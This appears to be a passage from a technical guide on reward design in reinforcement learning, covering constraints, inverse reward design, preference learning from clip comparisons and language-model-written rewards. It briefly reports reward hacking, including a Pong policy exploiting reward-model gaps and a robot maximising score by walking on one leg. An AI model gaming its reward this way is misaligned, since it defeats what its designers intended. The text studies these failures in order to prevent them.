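Every limit needs a detector, just as every event in a reward machine does. Detection is easier in a game than on a robot because the game engine already tracks whether a character is in lava. The policy also needs enough information to comply, so the arena agent received readings of the lava at 25 points around it. Roy concedes that some requirements are hard to express as yes-or-no tests.

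A designer can also set limits that can't all be met at once. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a multiplier that never stops growing often means its limit is impossible to meet. When multipliers are expressed as shares, the equivalent sign is presumably a share that stays high while the character keeps breaking the limit.

Limits on averages permit rare but serious failures. If every run has 100 steps, a 1% limit on the average time spent in lava allows one step in lava per run, or one run in a hundred spent entirely in lava. For a crash, which may last a single step, it is better to limit the share of runs with a crash. Even then, very rare events are hard to measure. Suppose the stakeholder accepts one crash in 100,000 trips, the car crashes at exactly that rate, and the software checks 2,000 trips before each update. About 98% of the checks will find no crash, and the multiplier will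 fall after each of them. When a check does find a single crash, the measured rate will be 50 times the limit.

Training can also swing back and forth. In the example with two routes, the character takes the bold route until the multiplier passes 1, then takes the cautious one until it drops back below 1. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this instability a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier. A common remedy is a PID controller, a feedback rule that responds to the current violation and its trend as well as the accumulated total.

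PID controllers themselves need tuning. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), lowering one controller setting from 1 to 0.001 raised the violation rate on a simulated task from 51% to 99.8%. *LOCU* (2026) reports that only a narrow range of settings was fairly stable with several limits at once. Both papers introduce competing methods, so neither is a neutral test, but practitioners should still expect some tuning.

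Ramirez and colleagues argue that tuning a step size is less risky than choosing weights, because a bad step size only makes the solution worse, whereas a bad weight changes the problem being solved. In a classification task with a 70% target, 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried gave results within a percentage point of the target, and none of 20 fixed penalties did. They recommend limits for firm requirements and penalties for preferences that people are willing to trade off. Loosening a limit is also a visible change to the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty can look like routine tuning.

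The case that limits are easier for people rests mostly on the judgement of researchers who set the limits themselves. Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* describes an early prototype that let game designers set the worst acceptable task performance, such as reaching the goal within 15 seconds. The software then increased the weight on the desired style of movement as far as that limit allowed. When the researchers left no room for slower performance, the character's style hardly changed, but when they relaxed the requirement, the character kept further from the walls, as they wanted. They acted as the designer themselves and said that they still needed a user study.

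## Writing a separate reward for each environment

A practitioner usually tests a reward function in several training environments, such as different room layouts or traffic scenes, and adjusts the weights or limits until the system behaves well in all of them. Changing a weight to fix one environment often spoils the behaviour in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) proposes writing a separate reward for each environment, which has to work only there. Software then infers a single reward function that accounts for all the separate rewards.

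### A written reward as evidence

The inference comes from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which treats a written reward as evidence about the true reward, the one that captures what the designer wants. Booth and colleagues see their study of experts as support for this approach.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces good behaviour in the training environment. What the same numbers would do elsewhere is irrelevant, because the designer never saw it. In the simplified form that Ratner and colleagues use, the probability of writing the weights v is

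P(v | w, M) = exp(β × G(v, w)) / Z(w)

- w is the true set of weights and M is the training environment
- G(v, w) is the return, scored with w, of the trajectory that is best under v in M
- β (beta) sets how skilled a designer the software assumes, and at β = 0 every reward is equally likely
- Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × G) over all the rewards the designer could have written, which makes the probabilities add up to 1

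By Bayes' rule, the probability that w is the true set of weights, given that the designer wrote v, is proportional to P(v | w, M) times the prior probability of w.

### Grass and lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that must reach a target, preferably without crossing grass. Its designer tests it on grass and dirt and forgets that the robot might encounter lava.

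Suppose the robot gets a reward of −1 for every step, and the designer sets one weight per square of grass and another per square of lava. In the training yard, a shortcut takes 6 steps, two of them on grass, and a dirt path takes 8. The designer wants the robot to use the path, so she sets the grass weight to −2 and leaves the lava weight at 0.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the true grass weight is either 0 or −2 and the true lava weight is either 0 or −10, with all four combinations equally likely at first. The designer could have written any of these four combinations. We set β to 1.

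Writing a grass weight of −2 produces the path, and writing 0 produces the shortcut. If the true weight is −2, the path is worth −8 and the shortcut −6 − 4 = −10, so the designer is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to write −2 as 0. If the true weight is 0, the path is still worth −8 but the shortcut is worth −6, so she is 7.4 times as likely to write 0 as −2. Since she wrote −2, the probability that the true weight is −2 is 7.4/8.4, or 88%.

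The lava weight makes no difference in a yard without lava, so the designer was equally likely to write 0 or −10 whether or not she wanted lava avoided. The probability that lava is harmful therefore stays at 50%, even though she wrote 0.

The robot now has to cross a second yard. It can go straight ahead in 5 steps, one of them on lava, or go round in 11 steps on dirt. Its choice depends on how it uses the uncertain lava weight:

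| How the robot scores a route | Straight ahead | Way round | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward as written | −5 | −11 | Lava |
| Average of the likely weights | −10 | −11 | Lava |
| Worst of the likely weights | −15 | −11 | Way round |

Averaging gives lava a weight of −5, which is not enough to justify six extra steps, so a robot that plans with the average crosses the lava. A robot that plans for the worst case goes around it, even though no one told it that lava is dangerous.

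The same caution applies to anything new. If the unfamiliar squares might be worth either +10 or −10, the robot plans for −10, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that it would also avoid a pot of gold.

Another weakness of worst-case planning is that its choice can depend on how the programmer encodes a feature. Suppose the programmer counts lava squares avoided instead of lava squares crossed, so that going round scores 1 and going straight scores 0. The weight on this feature is then either 0 or +10. Going round is still 6 worse than going straight if lava is harmless and 4 better if it is harmful, so the two versions describe the same problem. But the worst case is now −5 for going straight and −11 for going round, so the robot drives into the lava.

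To prevent this, the planner has to measure each return against a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three and got the best results with the average features of a run in the training environment. In the example, those runs contain no lava, so subtracting their features leads to the same choice under both ways of counting. The researchers expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

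The method was tested on simulated maps with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. Robots that combined the inference with worst-case planning entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. In the simplest tests, the robot already had a feature for lava. In harder tests, it had only 50 raw sensor readings per square, and it still avoided lava when the written reward was a weighted sum of those readings. When the reward instead depended on software that classified each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The researchers supplied all the written rewards, so these tests do not show how well the method handles real designers' mistakes.

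### Combining several rewards

With N training environments, the designer writes weights v₁ to v_N. Ratner and colleagues assume that each written reward depends only on the true reward and its own environment, so the probabilities multiply:

P(w | v₁, …, v_N) ∝ P(w) × P(v₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(v_N | w, M_N)

Suppose the designer sees the lava yard before the robot goes to work. She writes a second reward just for that yard, with −10 for lava and 0 for grass, because there is no grass there. The probabilities change as follows:

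| True grass weight | True lava weight | After the first yard | After both yards |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −10 | 44% | 88% |
| −2 | 0 | 44% | Under 1% |
| 0 | −10 | 6% | 12% |
| 0 | 0 | 6% | Under 1% |

Averaging the two written rewards would give −1 for grass and −5 for lava, and the robot would cross the lava. The inference gives average weights of about −1.8 and −10, which produce the right route in both yards. Averaging does worse because it counts the 0 written for a feature that is absent from a yard, even though that 0 carries no information.

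Ratner and colleagues plan with these average weights. This is convenient because it produces an ordinary reward function, but it lacks the protection of worst-case planning. If none of the training yards has lava, their robot could still drive into lava in a new yard.

### Does dividing the work help people?

Ratner and colleagues compared their method with the usual one, in which the designer writes a single reward for all the environments. They recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Everyone used both methods, adjusting weights with sliders until the planned route matched a route on the screen that came from a hidden true reward.

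In the first study, 30 people designed rewards for a robot that crosses grids with different kinds of terrain. None of the five training grids contained every terrain type. In the second study, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm, one each for its distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table.

The researchers measured the quality of each reward by its regret in new environments. Regret is the true reward the robot loses by following the written reward instead of taking the best route. Over the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51% less time on average and led to 70% less regret. Ratings for ease of use were 85% higher. All differences were statistically significant in both studies, though only narrowly for the time saved on the grids (p = 0.04).

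Some of this advantage could have come from the inference rather than from writing separate rewards. To check, Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the single rewards. This reduced regret, but separate rewards still did significantly better.

The studies made the task easier than it would be on a real project. Participants knew exactly which route they wanted, and some combination of slider settings was guaranteed to produce it. A warehouse manager would have to decide on the right behaviour herself, and the available features might not be able to express it. The participants also didn't choose the environments.

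### When the advantage shrinks

Three follow-up studies on the grids, with 80 people each, looked at when separate rewards are worthwhile. On average they still took 26% less time and led to 44% less regret, but the benefit depended on the environments:

| What the researchers varied | Clear advantage | Little or no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain types in each grid, out of five | 3 or 4 | 2 or 5 |
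| Number of grids | 5 | 3, 7 or 9, for time only |
| Range of rewards that work in each grid | Wide | Narrow, for regret |

If every grid contains all five terrain types, the designer has to balance all five weights each time, so dividing the work doesn't simplify it. With only two types per grid, both methods are easy. The evidence on terrain types is weaker than the rest because only the ratings for ease of use remained significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. With more grids, designers must write more rewards, which reduces the time saved, but the results were still better and people still found the process easier.

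But easy environments reveal less about the intended reward. In the first yard, any grass weight below −1 sends the robot along the dirt path, so an inference over more than two candidate weights could not distinguish −2 from −50. Ratner and colleagues similarly found that people finished faster in grids where many rewards worked, but the rewards inferred from those grids led to more regret in new ones.

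A practitioner can avoid this problem by adding another easy environment that limits the weight from the other side. Suppose a third yard has the same shortcut but a dirt path that takes 16 steps, and the designer now prefers the shortcut. The grass weight must then be above −5. Each yard is simple, and together they put the weight between −5 and −1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) also suggests, on theoretical grounds, that data from several environments can reduce the uncertainty that remains with just one.

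### Searching for environments where the reward fails

The designer who tested her robot only on grass and dirt had no reason to think of lava. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, have software look for environments that would prompt the designer to revise her reward. It works in a loop:

1. The designer writes a reward for the environments she has seen so far, or only for the newest one.
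2. The software updates the probability of each possible true reward.
3. It draws a set of candidate environments at random and estimates how much it would learn from the designer's reward for each.
4. It shows her the most informative one, and she starts again.

The amount learned is the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. One bit of entropy is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. After the first yard in the lava example, one bit of uncertainty remains about lava and about half a bit about grass. A second reward for the same yard would remove about 0.21 bits on average, while a reward for the lava yard would remove about 0.92, so the software would propose the lava yard.

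The software tended to find failures, even though He and Dragan did not program it to look for them. This happened because the current reward is often wrong where plausible rewards lead to different behaviour. They tested the method on a simulated car that has to change lanes among two other cars and two traffic cones, with a reward that weighs six features. With simulated designers, the search led to better rewards than picking environments at random or picking those with the most traffic and cones close to the car. It also found an almost empty road on which the car crashed, which a test based on crowding would have missed.

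They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own university to design rewards over four rounds. With the final rewards, the car broke fewer driving rules, such as staying on the road and not hitting anything, when the search had chosen the environments. The experts also noticed failures, such as narrowly missing another car, that software checking only for broken rules would not have shown them. The group was small and the task was simple, so this is modest evidence for real driving.

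The search can only propose environments that its simulator can produce, so if the simulator has no lava, the designer will never see any. But if an environment shows that the reward is missing something, the designer can add a feature. The software then works out what all the earlier rewards imply about the new feature's weight.

### What the inference takes for granted

The inference needs a list of features and a way to measure them. If none of the features the robot can measure distinguishes lava from dirt, no set of weights can keep it away from lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that the method will fail if none of the candidate rewards is close to the true one, which can happen if the true reward is not a weighted sum of the features.

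It also takes a lot of computing, because the software has to work out how the system would behave under each possible reward in each environment. To propose one environment, He and Dragan solved 32,000 planning problems, one for each combination of 500 possible rewards and 64 environments. This took four minutes because their simple car model let them solve hundreds of problems at once. Solving them one at a time, at the speed they report, would have taken about three and a half hours. If each problem needed an hour of reinforcement learning, proposing one environment would take more than three and a half years of computing. He and Dragan call using reinforcement learning directly for this step intractable.

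*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method also assumes the software knows which rewards the designer could have chosen and how the system behaves under each. The second assumption is reasonable when the system uses planning software. But a system that learns by trial and error may stop short of the best policy, and the designer may then approve a reward because of behaviour that more training would change.

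The most doubtful assumption is that designers usually write rewards that work in the environments they have seen. More than half of the 30 people who designed a reward for Hungry-Thirsty got it wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats errors as independent, while people may make the same mistake every time. Someone who scores each state by how good it seems will probably do so in every environment.

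If the designer had forgotten to change the lava weight from 0 in the second yard and never checked the route, the software would have assigned 98% probability to lava being harmless. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies what to do when two sources point to conflicting rewards because the software's model of at least one source is wrong. Its method falls back on a wider range of possible rewards instead of multiplying the probabilities. This is safer but less informative, and the paper tests it only in a toy environment. A simpler precaution is to show the designer the planned route in every training environment and have her approve it before the software uses her reward.

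### Work since 2025

Researchers now rarely ask people to write a separate reward for each environment. They have kept parts of the idea but mostly ask people to compare trajectories.

The most similar method is *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which searches for informative environments, as He and Dragan's does, but then asks the user which of two routes she prefers. In simulations, the inferred rewards were less accurate or took longer to learn without the environment search. In a user study, 25 people each answered six questions per task. For a delivery robot, the inferred rewards had a median correlation of 0.78 with the true reward, compared with 0.57 for a method that used random environments and routes. As in Ratner and colleagues' studies, the researchers told participants what the robot should do.

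Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, still start from a written reward, but they object that inverse reward design requires that reward to work almost perfectly in training. Their method learns a correction to it by comparing the system's behaviour with that of a reference policy, which can be mediocre. This took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, though a simulated person made them.

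*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) presents a method for non-experts that also helps them choose the features, which inverse reward design takes as given. The software tracks all the weights that agree with the user's answers so far, and the user makes more comparisons until the remaining range is narrow enough.

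## Learning a reward from comparisons between clips

Methods such as CRED use comparisons to set the weights on features that someone has already listed, but comparisons can also be used to learn a reward without such a list. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to predict reward from a system's raw observations and actions, using only people's choices between pairs of short video clips. The method was meant for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it or write a formula for it.

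### How the method works

The policy and the reward model both start untrained and improve together:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the return under the current reward model.
2. The software cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the resulting trajectories.
3. A person picks the better clip in each pair, calls it a tie or answers "can't tell".
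4. The software adjusts the reward model to fit the preference labels collected so far, and the policy continues training on the new rewards.

The reward model gives a number for every step. A clip's predicted return, G, is the sum of those numbers, without discounting. To get from predicted returns to a prediction of the person's choice, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

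P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂))

Only the difference between G₁ and G₂ matters, much as the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Training then reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

loss = −μ₁ log P(clip 1 preferred) − μ₂ log P(clip 2 preferred)

If the person picked clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. The values are reversed if they picked clip 2, and both are 0.5 for a tie. The software discards pairs marked "can't tell".

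Suppose the predicted returns are 3 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2. The model then gives a probability of e³/(e³ + e¹), or 88%, that the person will pick clip 1. If they do, the loss is only 0.13 and the model hardly changes. If they pick clip 2, the loss is 2.13, and training lowers the predicted return of clip 1 and raises that of clip 2. The push on each return equals the gap between the prediction and the answer, which is 0.88 here and would have been 0.12 if the person had picked clip 1. If training could move the two returns directly by 0.88, they would become 2.12 and 1.88, and the predicted probability for clip 1 would fall to 56%.

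Training on one label changes the weights of a network that scores every step of every clip, so it also changes the rewards for similar steps that nobody has judged. This is how a few hundred labels can guide a policy through millions of steps.

People also press the wrong key, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. This changes the 88% to 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.05, or about 84%. Because the prediction cannot exceed 95%, a mistaken answer on an obvious pair adds at most about 3 to the loss, however far apart the predicted returns are.

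### Choosing which pairs to show

To choose informative comparisons, the software trains several reward models (usually three) on different random samples of the labels. It draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs, has each model predict which clip the person will prefer, and shows the person the pairs on which the predictions vary most. Suppose the three models give clip 1 a 90%, 60% and 30% chance of being preferred in one pair, but all give it 50% in another. The software shows the first pair because any answer will count against at least one model. The second pair may simply consist of two equally good clips.

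Choosing pairs this way does not always help. Christiano and colleagues found that it made results worse on some tasks. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), the proposed method did worse overall across 12 simulated tasks with selected questions than with random ones, mainly because of very poor results on two tasks. A practitioner can reasonably start with random pairs and add a selection rule only if it helps on their task.

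### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on standard problems, hiding the true reward from the system, and on three new behaviours that had no reward function.

| Task | Human labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most, as good as the true reward or better on some |
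| Backflips with a one-legged robot | 900 | Flips, lands upright and repeats |
| Moving a two-legged robot forward on one leg | 800 | Learned |
| Keeping level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | Mostly level, but confused by changes of background |

Contractors labelled the clips for most of the standard tasks after reading a short description. They took three to five seconds per pair, so a task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labels for an Atari game cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. The researchers labelled the clips for the three new behaviours, and the backflip took them less than an hour. Each result with human labels on the standard tasks comes from a single training run, so the comparisons with the true reward are rough.

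In two cases, training on people's labels worked better than training on the true reward or on labels from a script that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Contractors comparing clips of a four-legged robot were told to prefer those where it stood upright, which helped it learn. In the racing game Enduro, they tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, so the system got useful feedback before it could pass a car. The method failed on the game Qbert, where the system never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are hard to follow.

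The contractors' instructions contained a good deal of reward design. Contractors were to judge the one-legged robot first on moving to the right, with height as a tiebreaker. For a robot arm, they were to prefer staying at a medium distance from the target over being near it for a while and then far away. A stakeholder who labels clips herself doesn't need to spell out her priorities, but anyone who hires labellers does.

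Labelling also has to continue during training. When Christiano and colleagues used only labels collected at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong without trying to score, which produced endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips, and the policy exploited the gaps. A learned reward function is therefore as open to reward hacking as a hand-written one, though new labels can correct it during training.

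### How PEBBLE reduced the number of labels

Much of the labelling effort at the start goes into clips of a robot moving at random, which are hard to judge. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) therefore has the robot explore on its own before anyone sees a clip. During this phase, the robot earns more reward the further each new state is from the most similar states it has already visited. It learns a variety of behaviours as a result, so people have more distinct clips to compare.

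PEBBLE also reuses old experience. Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that learn from fresh trajectories and then discard them, because rewards from an earlier reward model soon go out of date. PEBBLE stores every step and recalculates all the stored rewards each time the reward model changes.

On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels did as well as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. An updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method did worse than its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward, even though Lee and colleagues gave it more labels than PEBBLE. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in six robot-arm tasks. A script supplied the labels in all of these experiments.

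Lee and colleagues then provided the labels themselves, spending at most an hour on each behaviour. They taught the one-legged robot a backflip with 50 labels, compared with 900 in the earlier work. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because each team of experts judged its own robot by eye. A more telling result involved a two-legged robot. Under its standard, hand-written reward, it had earned the maximum score by walking on one leg, but with 200 labels it learned to walk on both.

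### Scripts and real people

Much of the later research has also relied on scripted labellers, which are cheap and make results easy to measure. Researchers sometimes add errors to the scripted labels. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates several kinds of error, including short-sightedness, plain mistakes and skipped questions, and changes 16% or 28% of the labels. In Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, labels from people ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful.

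People's judgments may differ from a script's for good reasons, though. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated single clips instead of comparing them, and often gave different ratings to clips with almost the same return under the benchmark's reward. Some of this variation is presumably inconsistency, but some may reflect qualities the benchmark's reward leaves out, such as smooth movement.

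Studies that do use human labels are often poor guides to how well a stakeholder would label clips. In *CLARIFY* (2025), the researchers labelled the clips themselves, with 20 to 100 labels per run. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) recruited five volunteers but, to help with close calls, showed them each clip's true return, which a real stakeholder would not have.

Labellers may also want different things. If half of them prefer speed and half prefer caution, a single reward model may suit neither group. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* suggests that this is probably why its algorithms had trouble with crowd-sourced labels. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) trains a reward model for each person and then has the models vote on every pair. Voting is a sensible way to reduce random error, but in the warehouse, hired labellers should probably not be able to outvote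 the manager.

### What people judge when they compare clips

The Bradley–Terry formula, as Christiano and colleagues used it, assumes that people prefer the clip that contains more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues questioned this assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). They describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first contains more reward because only the scrape carries a penalty, but most people would probably prefer the second.

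Their alternative is that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. If nothing happens by chance, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − (reward in the clip + V(end))

where V is the best return obtainable from a state. Suppose the warehouse cart gets −1 per move and is five moves from the dock. In one clip it drives two moves towards the dock, and in the other it drives two moves away. Both clips contain a reward of −2, so the usual assumption predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second has −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With regret in the formula in place of reward, the predicted share for the first clip is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98%.

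Knox and colleagues tested which assumption fits better by teaching people the rules of a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, with the rewards expressed in dollars, and collecting 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The average loss was 0.57 when they predicted the preferences from regret and 0.62 when they used the reward in each clip, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Regret was more accurate, but individual choices remained hard to predict, since the chosen answer typically got a probability of 57% under regret and 54% under reward.

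The choice mattered most when labels were scarce. With about 18 to 90 labels, rewards learned from regret led to near-optimal deliveries more often, but from about 180 labels upwards, both approaches always did. Regret is much harder to compute because the software must calculate the best possible return under every reward function it considers, and Knox and colleagues had to approximate it. Learning from regret also assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which may not hold for a task they don't know well.

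Using the simpler assumption when people actually judge by regret may do less harm than it seems. For one step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the negative of the regret is r + V(s′) − V(s), which is the formula for undiscounted potential-based shaping with V as the potential. A reward model that fitted such judgements perfectly would therefore learn a shaped version of the true reward, with the same best policy.

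If people credit a clip for ending in a promising position but ignore how promising its start was, the reward model may learn to reward promising positions in themselves, a mistake that Marklund and colleagues analysed. Where a simulator allows it, showing two clips that start from the same state removes the difference in how promising their starts were.

### Training the labellers or changing the question

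Designers could instead keep the software's assumption and ask people to adapt to it. Christiano and colleagues did this to some extent when they told contractors to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can be influenced in this way in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They again used a delivery game and taught everyone its rewards, then tried to steer some participants towards judging by the reward in the clip and others towards judging by regret.

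One experiment displayed the relevant number, either reward or regret, next to each clip. That would be impossible in a real project, where the true reward is unknown, but it shows how far people can be influenced. Other experiments trained people to work out the number, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The reward question was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the regret question was "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

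| Method (people per group) | Aimed at reward in the clip | Aimed at regret |
|---|---|---|
| Number on screen (39–43) | Labels fit better, learned reward better | Labels fit better, learned reward better |
| Training, same game (10) | Labels fit better, learned reward worse | Labels fit better, learned reward better |
| Training, then a new game (10) | Labels fit better, learned reward better | No change in fit, learned reward better |
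| New question only (9) | Labels fit slightly better, learned reward better | No significant change in fit, learned reward better |

"Better" means that the learned reward led to near-optimal behaviour more often than in the control group, and "worse" means less often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged this from graphs, without a significance test.

In the second row, people followed the instructions closely but produced less useful labels. The researchers' conclusion overlooks this failure and credits all the training with better learned rewards. They attribute the failure to a weakness in the assumption itself, because comparing rewards alone can leave the right reward function undetermined. As with the crash penalty for a self-driving car, ranking plain outcomes gives their order but not how large the rewards should be.

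Training people to calculate regret did not carry over to a new game, perhaps because they were tired by then. Participants without this training were already fairly close to judging by regret, which also left less room for improvement. A further experiment used a game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random exit. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where the vehicle ended up, but its only significant effect was to move them towards judging by regret.

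Each group had only nine or ten people, so these results don't support a standard wording, but they do suggest that the question is part of the method. A practitioner should write it carefully, try it on a few people and use the same wording throughout.

### Vision-language models as labellers

A vision-language model, which takes images and text, can do the labelling instead of a person. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the software gives such a model a written goal and two images, for example of a robot opening a drawer. As prompted, the model lists the elements the images have in common, then the differences that matter for the goal, and finally chooses between the images.

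An earlier approach skips comparisons and uses the similarity between an image and the written goal directly as the reward. *Preference VLM* (2025) calculated this score throughout an expert's run of a manipulation task and found that it followed the robot's progress only roughly. The paper concludes that vision-language models need fine-tuning with human feedback. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) also combines the two sources, taking most of its labels from a model and using a limited number of more reliable but expensive ones to improve that model.

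Machine labellers still have trouble with video. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) has its model compare single images because judging several images or a video is less reliable in complex scenes. But a single image doesn't show whether a gripper is closing on a cup or letting go of it. In Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, single frames were much less useful than clips. Comparing still images amounts to scoring states by how good they look, which was the mistake behind most of the invalid reward functions in Hungry-Thirsty.

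*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses a vision language model's comparisons for potential-based shaping. The comparisons determine only the potential, so the model's mistakes can slow learning but shouldn't change the best policy. Someone still has to write the underlying reward, though a sparse reward for success may be enough.

A model can also rank several images at once. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri and Kawada (2026) use the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to lists by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the images, then the best of the rest, and so on. They claim only that the results are competitive.

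Machine labels are easy to collect, but a model that misreads a scene will probably repeat the mistake, so more labels won't cancel it out. *VLP* (2025), which trains a model to predict preferences, compared the model's labels with correct ones on five tasks it had not been trained on. A practitioner can do the same on a small scale by labelling perhaps a hundred pairs by hand and counting how often the machine's labels match. The stakeholder still has to write the goal. If it mentions only opening the drawer, the labels may not penalize a robot that also knocks over a vase.

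### Clip length, ties and checks

Christiano and colleagues found that people need a moment to understand any clip, however short, and that beyond that, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. They chose the shortest clips for which judging time grew this way, because longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. Clips of one or two seconds suit a running robot, but a warehouse cart may need much longer ones, since the clip has to show the consequence the manager cares about.

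"Tie" and "can't tell" should be separate answers. If the predicted returns are 3 and 1, training on a tie pulls them towards each other with a strength of 0.38. That is right if the clips are equally good, but wrong if the robot was out of view in one of them. Some software, such as *SENIOR* (2025), doesn't distinguish the two answers and records an even split when a person cannot compare the clips.

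It makes sense to collect many labels early and then slow down. For the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of their comparisons from the untrained policy, then gradually reduced the rate. They also held about 37% of the labels out of each reward model's training to check that it was not just memorising answers. This check is most informative on clips from the latest policy, where the reward model is most likely to be wrong.

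A learned reward can predict preferences between clips well and still rank whole runs poorly, so the practitioner should also check it with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. She also has to watch the trained policy to notice problems such as a robot walking on one leg.

When a task's runs vary in length, comparisons between clips of equal length cannot distinguish a reward function that works from one that fails completely. Adding 0.2 to the reward for every move made the warehouse cart circle forever, but it raises the return of every four-move clip by 0.8, so the predicted preference doesn't change. Knox and colleagues report that, without a correction, the usual method performed catastrophically badly in grid worlds of this kind. The simplest remedy is to give every run the same length, for instance by leaving the cart parked at the dock until time is up. Christiano and colleagues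 also removed early endings from their tasks, because the ending itself can reveal what the task is.

### A reward that is hard to read

A practitioner who compares clips doesn't have to choose features, weights or a formula, but she has to make hundreds or thousands of judgements. The result is a neural network in which no single number stands for collisions or delay. If the cart scrapes pallets, she has to find clips that show scraping, collect labels for them, retrain the reward model and check that nothing else has changed, instead of simply raising a penalty.

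Each round also needs new trajectories, including bad ones, which can be slow to produce in a large simulator and dangerous on a real robot. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, avoid this by asking for comparisons between imagined outcomes. Other methods use preferences to revise reward code, which people can still read. A stakeholder who can already name the features that matter needs far fewer comparisons if she uses them only to set the weights, as in CRED. Learning the whole reward from clips makes most sense for behaviour like the backflip, which people can easily recognise but would struggle to break down into features.

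## Having a language model write the reward code

A language model can write the reward function as ordinary code, which a practitioner can read and change line by line, unlike a reward model learned from comparisons. The first version is often poor, so most such systems have the language model write many versions, train a policy on each, and use the results to write better ones. This automates the trial and error that practitioners do by hand.

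### How Eureka works

Most later systems build on a method that Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced in *Eureka* (2023). It uses the language model GPT-4 and works in rounds:

1. GPT-4 reads a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the state variables, such as the positions of a robot's fingertips.
2. It writes 16 reward functions, each made up of named components.
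3. Software trains a policy on each reward function and scores the policy on the task metric.
4. GPT-4 receives the code of the best reward function, with a record of how the task metric and each component changed during training.
5. It writes 16 revised versions, and the cycle repeats.

Each search lasts five rounds, with up to 16 training runs per round. Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches for each task and kept the best result, so designing one reward function took up to 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 training runs.

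Writing 16 versions at once guards against code that crashes. Even if four programs in five failed to run, the chance of all 16 failing would be 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%. On every task in the experiments, at least one of the first 16 programs ran.

The record of components is useful because the task metric shows that a policy failed but not why. The instructions tell GPT-4 to rewrite the whole function if the success rate stays near zero, to rescale, rewrite or drop any component that hardly changes during training, and to rescale any component that is much larger than the rest. When the researchers removed this record and reported only the task metric, the average score on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

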